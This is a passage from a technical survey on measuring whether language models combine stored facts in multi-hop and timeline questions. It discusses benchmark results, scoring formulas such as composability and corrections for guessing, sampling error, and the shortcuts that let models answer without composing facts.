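In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues taught three open models 542 facts about 29 events. They trained the models first on 210 news articles that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote from the facts, then on pairs of better and worse answers to practice questions. The better answers to multi-hop questions included the intermediate steps, so the results concern written reasoning, not latent composition. Some practice questions could not be answered from the facts, and the better response to these was to decline.

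The table shows the results on 1,314 test questions. The last column gives the score that p^k predicts for three hops, where p is the one-hop score.

| Model | One-hop | Multi-hop | Causal | Three independent hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% | 67% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 73.5% | 35.0% | 83.0% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.1% | 49.9% | 91.8% | 76% |

Olmo's multi-hop score is close to what its errors on single facts would predict, but Llama's and Gemma's scores are well below what theirs would predict. This calculation is only a guide because the one-hop questions may not cover the facts used in the chains. Some of those facts may also not be new to the models, since the events take place in real countries and half of the World Cup players are real. Only a test of every fact in each chain could show how many of the failures are failures to combine facts.

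A causal question requires only a relevant event and a trend, and common sense can often supply the trend, whereas a multi-hop question requires one exact answer. The high causal scores therefore do not mean that models reason about causes better than they follow chains of facts. The trained models were particularly weak on exact values. In 64% of the cases where putting facts in the prompt worked better than training, the question was about a number, such as a wind speed.

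Multi-hop questions were also hard when the model didn't have to remember the facts. With all 542 facts in its prompt, a Llama model that hadn't been trained on them answered 92.9% of one-hop questions correctly but only 53.5% of multi-hop questions.

Scores depended heavily on how the models were taught the facts. With each of four techniques that directly edit a model's parameters, Llama scored at most 11% on one-hop questions and 5% on multi-hop questions. It had barely learned the facts, so its multi-hop scores can't be used to judge whether it could combine them. When the three models were trained only on final answers, without the steps, they averaged 13.5% on multi-hop questions, compared with 43% for the main method, although they also recalled fewer single facts.

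Llama learned and combined facts more easily when there were fewer of them. After learning 150 facts about 15 disasters, the main version scored 95.4% on one-hop questions and 61.4% on multi-hop questions. Another version learned the same facts, but its training alternated between event questions and general ones at every step. It had the same one-hop score but scored 72.3% on multi-hop questions. However, it declined only 3% of the questions about events and details it had never learned, compared with at least 70% for the main version. Much of the 11-point gain may therefore have come from attempting questions that the main version declined, rather than from combining facts better.

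## Timeline questions: dates, order and overlap

Timeline questions, such as "Who was chancellor of Corvane when Dree burned?", depend on dates as well as entities. Many of the facts they rely on are true only for a time, so some databases add a date to the triple. In *Plan of Knowledge*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write dated facts as quadruples of subject, relation, object and time. One of their examples is Lionel Messi's membership of FC Barcelona, which ended in 2021. A term of office needs both a start and an end, as in (Corvane, chancellor, Anna Voss, 1902, 1908).

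The term "temporal reasoning" covers many tasks, most of which require a comparison or a calculation as well as recall. *Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2023) uses "multi-hop" for questions with several time expressions rather than questions that need several linked facts.

### What each operation requires

The table adds two facts to the invented world: Nils Aro won Corvane's poetry prize in 1911, and King Oskar of Halmark reigned from 1905 to 1910.

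| Operation | Question | Facts to recall | What to do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a date as a bridge | Who won Corvane's poetry prize in the year of the Treaty of Osk? | Treaty, 1911; Aro won the 1911 prize | Look up the prize for 1911: Nils Aro |
| Match a date to an interval | Who was chancellor of Corvane when Dree burned? | Fire, 1906; Voss, 1902 to 1908 | Check that 1906 falls within the term: Anna Voss |
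| Order two events | Which came first, the Fire of Dree or the Treaty of Osk? | Fire, 1906; treaty, 1911 | Compare the years: the fire |
| Compute a duration | How many years separate the Fire of Dree and the Treaty of Osk? | Fire, 1906; treaty, 1911 | Subtract: five |
| Find the next or previous event | Who was the next chancellor after Anna Voss? | The terms of Voss and the other chancellors | Find the first term that starts after hers: Tomas Reyl |
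| Compare two intervals | Which chancellors of Corvane held office during King Oskar's reign? | The reign, 1905 to 1910; both chancellors' terms | Find every term that overlaps it: Voss and Reyl |

Only the prize question is a pure chain of lookups, but it can still be hard. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models did far worse when the bridge was a year than when it was a country.

Like intersection questions, the ordering and duration questions have no bridge entity. They test whether a model can use two facts together, but not whether it can follow a chain.

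The question about the next chancellor, like one about someone's grandfather, may need only one stored fact, because histories often state directly who succeeded whom. A less familiar sequence is a better test. Qian, Zhang and colleagues split the question of who first investigated China after Ségolène Royal into four steps: find the date of Royal's investigation, find later investigations of China, sort them by date and take the earliest.

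Interval matching tolerates some date errors. A model that wrongly dates the Fire of Dree to 1904 will still name Voss, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model has stored the right year. A strict check of the single facts would exclude this question, even though the model's approximate date was close enough to answer it.

Two periods can relate in more ways than a date and a period can. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed 13 possible relations, such as one period containing another or ending just as another starts. Kim, Wang and colleagues generated questions for all 13 in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (2025). When given the dated facts, models did best with exact matches such as "in 2025" and struggled with containment and partial overlap, which require checking both ends of a period.

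### Separating recall from date operations

A model that fails to identify who was chancellor when Dree burned may have stored the date of the fire, 1906, and the chancellors' terms, but be unable to work out whose term included that year. One way to test this is to put the dates in the question: "Anna Voss was chancellor from 1902 to 1908 and Tomas Reyl from 1908 to 1913. Who was chancellor in 1906?" The original error is good evidence of a failure to combine stored facts only if the model answers this question correctly and can recall each fact separately.

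Wang and Dong (2026) made this comparison on a larger scale in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*. Each of their 600 puzzles gives several clues, such as a historical event, the president in office or a day of the week, and the model must list every date that fits. A second version replaces clues that require outside knowledge with the dates themselves. The models could write out their reasoning, and an answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right dates.

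OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the original puzzles and 84.7% of those with the dates spelled out. The smaller GPT-5 nano went from 15.8% to 60.2%. GPT-5 still failed about 15% of the puzzles when it had nothing to recall about the clues. Its 29-point improvement with explicit dates could come from missing facts or from trouble using known ones in the original puzzles. Web search improved the scores, but models nearly always did best with explicit dates. Since the events were easy to look up, missing knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

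### The problem of guessing

As with other two-way comparisons, blind guessing gets half of all "which came first" questions right. If a model knows the answers to a share k of such questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1.

A score of 80% therefore corresponds to recalling 60% of the answers, and a score of 50% to recalling none. The formula assumes that the remaining answers are random, but a model may have stored the rough period of each event, which can be enough to place a railway strike after a siege without recalling the date of either.

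One remedy is to ask for a number, such as how many years separate the two events. This makes a lucky guess less likely, although small numbers are still easy to guess. A model that dates both events a year too early will also still get the right difference.

A test can ask which of two events happened first, then ask again with the events named in the opposite order, and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that always picks the first event named then scores zero, and one that picks at random scores 25%. A less strict version is a balanced set, in which the earlier event is named first in half the questions. A model that always picks the first event named then scores 50%, no better than chance.

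Longer lists make a correct guess less likely. Three events have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so a random order has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. The chance falls to 1 in 120 with five events and 1 in 40,320 with eight.

Marking a whole list wrong for one mistake can hide a great deal of correct ordering. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) first asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only the events it dated correctly, so that sorting them would test stored facts. The model correctly sorted every two-event list, but only 45% of five-event lists, 10% of ten-event lists and none of the 20-event lists. Yet their measure of rank agreement implies that about 94% of the pairs within the five-event and 20-event lists were in the right order.

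Models that reasoned before answering did far better. GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted lists of 2 to 43 US presidents perfectly. With minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 performed about as badly as GPT-4.1 on long lists.

But the presidents form a famous sequence, which a model may have memorized whole. GPT-4.1 put the full set of 43 in almost perfect order but made more mistakes with random selections of 10 to 25. In a trial with 30 names, Claude went through the presidents' terms in order in its written reasoning and noted which names were not on the list. Filtering a memorized list is sensible, but it doesn't require recalling 30 dates and comparing them, so the obscure events are a better test of combining facts.

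### Four benchmarks that supply the facts

Four benchmarks from 2025 cover most of these operations. All of them put the relevant facts in the prompt, so none directly measures how well models combine stored facts.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TIME*, have 38,522 questions based on Wikidata, news articles and long conversations. They divide them into three levels:

- basic tasks, such as finding a date, computing a duration or saying which of two events came first;
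- questions that identify a fact by its time, such as a man's occupation between 1967 and 1973 or his second job;
- questions about several events, which involve finding overlaps, sorting a timeline or working out what would follow if a date changed.

Programs and language models produced the questions. People reviewed and corrected a sample, and the corrected versions matched the originals 89% of the time, so errors in the questions or answers may have lowered some scores.

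*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) avoids real facts. In one part, a program creates a random network of entities and relations and turns it into sentences such as "E11 was the R21 of E23 from 1983 to 1985." This part has 2,800 questions of eight types. The other part has 1,850 date calculations, such as finding the earliest day to renew a driver's license, based on questions that people helped write.

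*ETRQA* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with real Wikidata facts but replaces the names with codes. Its roughly 160,000 questions can restrict the time period, compare events by order or duration, or do both. The restriction can be explicit ("in 2009"), relative ("in the second year before 2001") or implicit, where another event supplies the date. The implicit type is closest to a multi-hop timeline question. Asking which team LeBron James played for longest between 2009 and 2015 combines a restriction with a comparison.

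The next table matches the categories as closely as possible. The column for Fatemi and colleagues shows the average score of five models from 2024. The column for Wei and colleagues shows OpenAI's o3-mini on Wikidata questions, with about 30 per category. The last column shows Luo and colleagues' best model overall, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training in reasoning. The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so scores are easier to compare within a column than across a row.

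| Task | Fatemi and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an event's date | 92% | 81% | – |
| Find what was true at a given time | 64% | 82% | 94% |
| Find what was true at the time of another event | 64% | – | 90% |
| Find overlapping facts | – | 54% | – |
| Say which came earlier | 57% | 93% | – |
| Pick an event by its position, such as first or last | 67% | 53% | 88% |
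| Find an event next to or near another | 56% | 49% | – |
| Compute a length of time | 74% in years, 15% in days | 49% | 47% |
| Sort a timeline | 32% | 33% | – |

These scores are old, but they show how much the operation matters. Replacing a given date with another event adds a lookup. This made no difference to the average in Fatemi and colleagues' test and lowered the score of Luo and colleagues' best model by only four points. Sorting and calculating exact durations lowered scores much more. The extra lookup is evidently not the main difficulty when the facts are in the prompt, but it could be when a model has to recall them.

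Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the drop from 92% to 64% in the first two rows comes from having to place a date within an interval. Another possible reason is that the harder questions name only one of the entities in the fact, which makes the right fact more difficult to find. The easier questions name both, as in "At what time did E69 start being the R90 of E22?"

Duration questions vary widely in difficulty. To find how many years a relation lasted, a model only has to subtract one year from another. One of Fatemi and colleagues' questions is harder. It gives two people's birth dates and asks, "When William was 400 days old, how old was Stella in days?" To answer, a model has to use the lengths of the months and check for leap years. When GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got duration questions wrong, they were within a day of the right answer more than a fifth of the time. In Luo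 and colleagues' test, models with extra reasoning training sometimes failed to compare durations because they reached the length limit before giving an answer.

The fourth benchmark, *UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can construct a timeline themselves. It has 10,800 questions about packages that travel by truck and airplane. A question may ask where a package is at a given time, where it is a certain number of hours before or after that time, or where it would be if one step took longer.

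The easy version gives the start and end of every step, and the medium version gives its start and duration. The hard versions give only each step's duration. The steps happen one after another in the serial version and can happen at the same time in the parallel version. GPT-4o averaged 94% on the easy version, 93% on the medium one, 50% on the hard serial one and 43% on the hard parallel one. On small samples of the hard versions, three people averaged 93% on the serial one and 84% on the parallel one.

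Uddin and colleagues also examined 60 of GPT-4o's errors on the hard questions. In serial cases, the most common error was leaving out a step. In parallel cases, 70% of the errors came from treating simultaneous steps as consecutive, for example by adding the loading times of two packages that workers loaded together. The model had every fact it needed, so it failed at building the timeline rather than at recall.

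Questions in the same category may not test the same skill. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested the common division between calculating with dates and understanding order and other relations in time. They trained six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on one type of question from either *Test of Time* or an older benchmark. The models improved by 7 to 23 points on new questions from the same set, but their average change on the other benchmark's questions of the same type was between −3 and +1 points. The models had apparently learned to handle a particular set of questions rather than a general skill with dates.

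Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate what each question demanded. In *Test of Time*, it rated 679 questions about relations in time as requiring substantial quantitative reasoning, but only 41 of the arithmetic questions. Across the benchmarks, the researchers found that performance depended more on knowledge than on quantitative or logical reasoning, so a low score in a category called "temporal logic" is weak evidence of a problem with logic.

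### Turning them into tests of stored facts

Supplying the facts doesn't stop a model from using what it already knows. Uddin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could answer 33 to 44% of questions from three older benchmarks without the accompanying documents. When they replaced the answers in the documents with other names, the model did worse than with the original documents. In a single example from Fatemi and colleagues, Google's Gemini Advanced was given a dated list of Chelsea's coaches and correctly said that Frank Lampard, in a brief second term, came before Mauricio Pochettino. It chose the wrong coach when codes replaced the names.

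To test stored facts properly, researchers would have to remove the supplied facts and check that the model can recall each one. How to do this depends on the benchmark:

- For Wei and colleagues' Wikidata questions, they could remove the passage and keep only questions whose dates and periods the model knows.
- For Luo and colleagues' questions, they would also have to restore the real names.
- For Fatemi and colleagues' questions about invented relations, they could give the entities ordinary names and train a model on the dated facts before asking anything.
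- For Uddin and colleagues' questions, they could do the same with the delivery schedules, or switch to well-known journeys, such as an explorer's stops on a voyage.

To test recall, a researcher could replace the supplied-fact question "E1 was chancellor from 1902 to 1908, and the fire was in 1906. Who was chancellor during the fire?" with "Who was chancellor of Corvane when Dree burned?", which leaves out the dates. The researcher would also test each fact and the comparison separately. Questions about imaginary delays can't test recall alone, because the prompt has to state the delay.

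Kim and colleagues show how to produce real timeline questions in bulk by joining a table of Olympic Games to a table of national leaders. One such question is "Who was president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics?" Their program uses only combinations, such as a country and an office, that lead to one answer at any given time. A country usually has only one president at a time, so that combination works, but "government minister" doesn't because a country has several.

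### Changing facts and uncertain dates

A model's knowledge of facts that change, such as who is chancellor, normally stops at its training cutoff, the date of its latest training text. Uddin and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-4 questions whose answers were correct as of 2023. The version with knowledge up to December 2023 answered at least twice as many correctly as the one with knowledge up to September 2021. The researchers assume the cutoff is the main difference between the versions, since OpenAI has not published the details. If they are right, the improvement comes from newer knowledge rather than better reasoning.

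Asking about a fixed date in the past avoids most of this problem, but a model may still have stored only part of a fact. If its training text ended while Reyl was in office, it may have stored the start date of his term but not the end date. If asked who held the office in 1915, it might wrongly name him. Question writers can avoid such cases by using only periods that ended well before the training cutoff.

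A correct name also doesn't prove that the model knows the dates. Kim and colleagues asked eight models about current facts, such as who holds an office, and told them to include the relevant dates. On the Wikipedia-based questions, the models averaged 57% for the answer alone, but only 35% when the dates had to be right too. Scoring the dates is therefore useful in a timeline test, although the model must then write them out.

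Dates can also be too coarse. Both Voss and Reyl were chancellor during 1908, so "Who was chancellor in 1908?" has two right answers. South Korea had two presidents in 1988, but only Roh Tae-woo was in office during the Seoul Olympics. A question writer can give a month or day, avoid years in which an office changed hands, or accept both names. Fatemi and colleagues address a similar problem in their counting questions by stating that relations starting or ending in a boundary year should be included.

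More precise dates make questions less ambiguous but harder. Luo and colleagues' best model got 90% of year-level questions right, 80% of month-level ones and 76% of day-level ones. A model that fails only on day-level questions may have trouble with the calendar rather than with linking facts.

Some events have more than one valid date because calendars differ. George Washington was born on February 11, 1731, by the calendar Virginia then used, and on February 22, 1732, by the modern one. In *SPAN* (2025), which tests reasoning across calendars, models averaged only 34.5%. A question that mixes calendars therefore requires a difficult conversion as well as recall.

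When historians disagree about a date, a writer can still ask an interval question if every proposed date gives the same answer. If some historians dated the Fire of Dree to 1905 and others to 1906, Anna Voss would be chancellor either way. If the proposed dates were 1906 and 1909, the question would have no settled answer, and the writer should drop it. A duration question wouldn't work in either case, because even a one-year disagreement changes the result.

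## Scoring composition separately from knowledge

Raw accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, doesn't show whether the model got a question wrong because it lacked a fact or because it failed to combine facts it knew. It can also rise simply because a model has learned more facts.

A language model that does better on the separate steps of a task isn't necessarily better at combining them. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on 18 two-step tasks, which covered translation and arithmetic as well as facts. For each task, they measured how often the model got both steps right separately and how often it then also got the combined question right. Across the tasks, they found zero correlation between the two rates.

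### From accuracy to composability

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions, tells it to give only the answer, and then asks about each fact separately. The model gets the first fact right in 800 cases, the second in 750 and both in 600.

| Facts the model knows | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 210 | 35% |
| One or neither | 400 | 90 | 22.5% |
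| All questions | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Raw accuracy is the average of the first two rows, weighted by their number of questions: 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 22.5% = 30%. If the model learned enough facts to know both in 800 cases, and its accuracy in each row stayed the same, its raw accuracy would rise to 32.5% without the model getting better at combining facts. Another model might know both facts in only 300 cases but get 210 of those questions right, along with 90 of the rest. Its raw accuracy would also be 30%, although it answers correctly 70% of the time when it knows both facts.

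In the formulas below, N is the number of questions and C the number of right answers. K is the number of questions whose facts the model knows, and R is the number of right answers among those. S is the number of right answers that the researcher excludes because the model may have skipped a hop.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | C / N | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Accuracy given both facts | R / K | 210 / 600 = 35% |
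| Compositionality gap | (K − R) / K | 390 / 600 = 65% |
| Composability | (R − S) / (K − S) | 150 / 540 = 28% |

The gap and the accuracy given both facts add up to 100%. Some researchers instead divide the 390 failures by all 1,000 questions, which gives a gap of 39%. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap this way in their text, but when they compare models, they divide by only the questions whose single steps the model gets right. This is better for comparing models, because dividing by all questions would give a gap of zero to a model that got no single steps right.

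To calculate composability, the researcher also asks each question without its head entity. "In which town was Mara Lind's sister born?" becomes "In which town was the sister born?" If the model still answers "Dree", its right answer to the full question is poor evidence that it combined two facts. In the example, the model does this for 60 of the 210 questions it answered correctly.

Excluding those 60 questions is a compromise, because a model that can guess an answer may still have combined the facts when it saw the full question. The true rate would be 35% (210 out of 600) if the model did so on all 60 questions, and 25% (150 out of 600) if it did so on none. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the model would combine facts as often on them as on the rest.

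Researchers can also apply the exclusion to questions the model got wrong. Biran and colleagues dropped a question whenever the model could answer either of two shortened versions, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", even if it missed the full question. This left 86 to 90% of their questions, depending on the model. In the worked example, if the model could also answer a shortened version of 20 questions it missed in full, composability would be 150 out of 520, or 29%.

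Before testing any model for *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) dropped every chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not next to each other. This filter is the same for every model, but a model may have read about a direct link that Wikidata lacks. They found that three open models, each scored only on chains whose facts it knew, answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning.

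### Right answers without both facts

The model in the example correctly answers 90 of the 400 questions for which it lacks at least one fact, even though it shouldn't be able to answer any of them by combining stored facts.

The model may have the facts for some of these questions. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that a model can fail to produce a fact in 1,000 attempts even when its internal states show that it fully knows the fact. But faulty checks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the model combines facts 35% of the time when it has both, the researcher must have misjudged about 257 of the 400 questions for faulty checks to account for all 90.

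The model may also have guessed, or stored a direct link between the head and the answer. In an example from *NeuroFaith* (2025), a model correctly answered "France" to a two-hop question but named the wrong bridge, the film director Alain Resnais, when explaining its answer.

If the model can get 22.5% of questions right without combining facts, it might do so for 135 of the 600 questions whose facts it knows, more than twice the 60 found using the shortened questions. The correction for guessing on "which came first" questions then gives (35 − 22.5) / (100 − 22.5), or about 16%, as the share of the remaining questions that it answers by combining facts.

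This estimate is rough because the two groups of questions differ. Facts that the model knows tend to be more famous, so it may have stored more direct links for them, in which case 16% is too high. If some of the 90 right answers came from combining facts that the researcher failed to detect, 16% is too low. Even so, those answers are a reason to suspect that removing the head entity did not reveal every shortcut.

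### Sampling error

Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for right-or-wrong questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. In the example, it runs from 27 to 33% for raw accuracy and from 24 to 32% for composability, which rests on only 540 questions. The model's accuracy is 12.5 points higher when it knows both facts, with a margin of 5.6 points, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

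Small tests can show that a gap exists between knowing facts and combining them, but they can't measure it well. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters knew nearly every individual fact in 20 two-hop chains but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 12 out of 20 runs from about 39 to 81%. Changing the wording raised one model's score from 12 to 14.

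The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If 30 of them have France as the intermediate step, a model that has trouble with France may miss many of them. Miller's solution is to group related questions and add a term for the correlation between scores within each group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error. A similar increase in the worked example would widen the margin for composability from about 4 points to 11.

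None of these intervals allow for mistakes in deciding which facts the model knows.

### Deciding whether a model knows a fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked four questions about each fact, two worded in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For each question they sampled eight answers, and they counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four questions right. Without written reasoning, the strongest models failed this test for 25 to 33% of facts. Yet the same models could complete 95 to 98% of the facts when given the text leading up to them.

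A multi-hop question uses each fact in only one direction, so requiring a model to recall each fact in both directions would discard some questions unnecessarily. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between wordings close to Wikipedia's text and more natural ones. But the overall results could look the same even if each wording worked better for some facts and worse for others, so a single wording may be misleading about a particular fact. The task can matter too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model uses different parameters for the same fact in different tasks.

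In the worked example, the same model's accuracy given both facts could rise or fall from 35% depending on how many wordings it must answer correctly. Requiring a right answer to every wording might leave 500 questions, of which the model answers 190 (38%) correctly. Requiring a right answer to at least one wording might leave 700, of which it answers 225 (32%) correctly.

The number of answers sampled per fact also matters. Suppose a model gives each of two facts correctly 90% of the time. It passes both checks 81% of the time if the researcher takes one answer per fact, but about 99% of the time if the researcher takes eight and requires at least five to be right. Miller also recommends sampling each main question repeatedly and scoring it by its average, but advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Lowering it can change the average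 score as well as the variation.

A multiple-choice check is easier to pass because the model only has to recognize the fact. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-hop questions, each with at least one step of arithmetic or other quantitative reasoning. When models got all four single questions right, they also got the combined question right about 60% of the time without written reasoning. All the questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and correcting for this reduces the 60% to about 47%. Models may also have guessed some of the single answers correctly.

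Researchers don't always check the same facts for right and wrong answers. Biran and colleagues, who were studying how models work internally, included a failure only if the model knew both facts, but included a success if it knew the first. They also limited the number of questions for each type of bridge entity. Their 388 successes and 351 failures for one Llama 2 model therefore can't be used to calculate a composition rate.

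Knowledge of the single facts has to be checked separately for each model. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, so its raw accuracy is nearly the same as its accuracy on questions where it knows both facts. There was no similar check on GPT-4, so some of its many failures may have come from missing facts.

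### Marking the answers

A program that accepts only one form of a name can create a false gap between a model's scores on single facts and on combined questions. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), eight models all failed 124 multi-hop questions under exact matching. The form of the answer, such as "NBC" instead of "National Broadcasting Company", caused 14.5% of these failures, and missing knowledge caused 51.6%. The list of accepted names should be the same for the single facts and the combined question. If "NBC" is accepted for the single fact but not for the combined question, the model will appear to know the fact but be unable to use it.

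The answer format can determine whether written reasoning appears to help or hurt. In Gu and colleagues' test, written reasoning raised the multiple-choice score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 55% to 73% but lowered its exact-match score on open questions from 21% to 15%.

Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. If the model in the worked example declined to answer 100 of the 600 questions whose facts it knows, it would score 210 out of 600, or 35%, with refusals counted as wrong, and 210 out of 500, or 42%, with refusals left out. The first figure measures how often the model produces the answer, and the second measures how often it is right when it tries. Calderon and colleagues left out refusals and partly correct answers in their single-fact checks, where these made up less than 5% of responses.

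Some replies contain the right answer but shouldn't get full credit. "Dree or Osk" names two towns, so a test that asks for one should mark it wrong. "Ilse Lind, who was born in Dree" is correct, but it shouldn't count toward a score for latent composition, because the model wrote the bridge entity, Ilse Lind, before the answer.

A model may also answer with only the bridge. In the test with 20 chains, models often answered "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This wrong answer is worth recording because it suggests that the model found the bridge but then failed to take the second hop.

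*CaKE* (2025) divides failures differently, by checking whether a model that missed a question can still succeed when a different first fact leads to the same bridge. If it can, the paper classes the failure as inconsistent, since the model can use the second fact in some chains but not in others.

### Comparing models on shared facts

Each model has its own set of known facts, so two models' composability scores may be based on different questions. Comparative composability avoids this by scoring models only on questions whose facts all of them know. A model's score is R* / K*, where K* is the number of these questions left after removing any that the researcher excludes for any model, and R* is the number of those that the model answers correctly.

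Suppose a second model, B, takes the same 1,000-question test as the first, A. B has both facts stored for 700 questions, including 500 of the 600 for which A has both. The table ignores exclusions to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that both models know | 190 of 500 (38%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |
| Facts that only this model knows | 20 of 100 (20%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |
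| All questions whose facts this model knows | 210 of 600 (35%) | 245 of 700 (35%) |

The models look equal on their own sets of questions, but B does better on the shared ones. B knows more facts that are hard to combine, which lowers its overall score.

Testing both models on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Treating the two scores as independent gives the 6-point difference a margin of error of 6.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question instead. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 4.3 points, and B's lead is statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to more than two models.

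The drawback is a selection effect, because the facts that every model knows are mostly famous. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references rises with model size and with how often a topic appears in training text. Larger models mainly add rarer facts. In Calderon and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from rarely visited ones.

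Adding a small model to a comparison therefore limits every model to the facts that the small one has stored. Training text is also more likely to mention famous entities together, so models may have stored more of the answers directly. Comparative composability ranks models fairly on familiar facts, but its scores may overstate how well any of them combines obscure ones. Reporting the shared and unshared questions separately, as in the table, makes this visible.

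Longer chains cause a similar problem even with a single model. If the model has an 80% chance of knowing each fact, independently of the others, it will know every fact in 64% of two-hop chains but only 26% of six-hop chains. The long chains whose facts it all knows will tend to consist of famous facts, so comparing them with the two-hop chains may understate how much harder it is to combine more facts.

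### Reporting by family and bridge type

Two models can also change places when the mix of questions changes. In this example, both know all the facts.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Country as bridge | 80% | 60% |
| Year as bridge | 10% | 20% |
| Average, half country and half year | 45% | 40% |
| Average, one-tenth country and nine-tenths year | 17% | 24% |

C has the higher average if more than a third of the questions have a country as the bridge, and D has the higher average if fewer do. Neither average shows which model combines facts better in general. The second mix is plausible, since SOCRATES has an even larger share of questions with a year as the bridge.

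Real scores shift in the same way. On the full set of two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and Claude Opus 4 scored 31%. On a set with better-known facts, they scored 53% and 52%. The final hop in that set was always to find either the chemical element with a given atomic number or the US state that joined the union in a given position. The set had no questions about award winners, and Greenblatt tentatively attributes the change to Gemini being much better at recalling them.

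Researchers should therefore report results separately for relationship, event-participant and timeline questions, and for each type of bridge within them. They can add an average if they state the weights. Publishing the result for every question would let readers calculate the average for a different mix of questions.

Reporting a separate score for each group of questions requires more questions overall. Dividing the 540 in the worked example equally among three families and four types of bridge would leave 45 in each group, and a score of 28% would have a margin of error of 13 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 310 usable questions per group. If only 54% remain after the knowledge checks and exclusions, as in the example, the researcher would have to write about 570 per group.

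## Right answers without composition

A model can have stored both facts behind a question and answer it correctly without combining them. A shortcut is any route to the right answer that skips at least one of the intended hops. Testing each fact separately therefore does not reveal whether the model used a shortcut.

### Five kinds of shortcut

The most studied shortcut arises when training text mentions the head and the answer together. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, give the example "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". A model is meant to identify France first, but so many texts mention the Eiffel Tower and Paris together that it can link them directly. The researchers contrast this with a question about the main language of the country where Machu Picchu is located, which is meant to require identifying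 Peru. A model might skip that step too, since a travel guide may well mention both Machu Picchu and Spanish.

How often a question's head entity and its answer appear together in training depends on the facts and on what counts as appearing together. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) used a controlled set of facts, in which 528 of 6,133 two-hop test questions had a head and an answer that also appeared together in a single training fact. A model that relied entirely on such pairs could score at most 8.6%. Real documents are much longer than single facts, so many more pairs of names appear together in them.

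A second shortcut is to give an answer that is common for the relation. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. But the United States has hosted more Summer Olympics than any other country, so a model that always answers "the United States" will be right here without using any information about Johansson. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* includes a baseline that always gives the most common entity of the right type for the last relation.

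Part of a name can also give away the answer. If a model is asked which country the founder of a firm called the Denmark Steel Company was born in, "Denmark" is a good guess even if the model doesn't know who the founder was. People's names can also provide clues. A model that has never encountered a footballer named Giovanni Rossi can still guess that the official language of his native country is Italian.

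Some descriptions are so familiar that they work as names. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" The question nominally has two hops, first to Andrew Johnson and then to his birthday. But texts so often call Johnson the 17th president that a model can treat the phrase as another name for him, which makes the question closer to a one-hop question.

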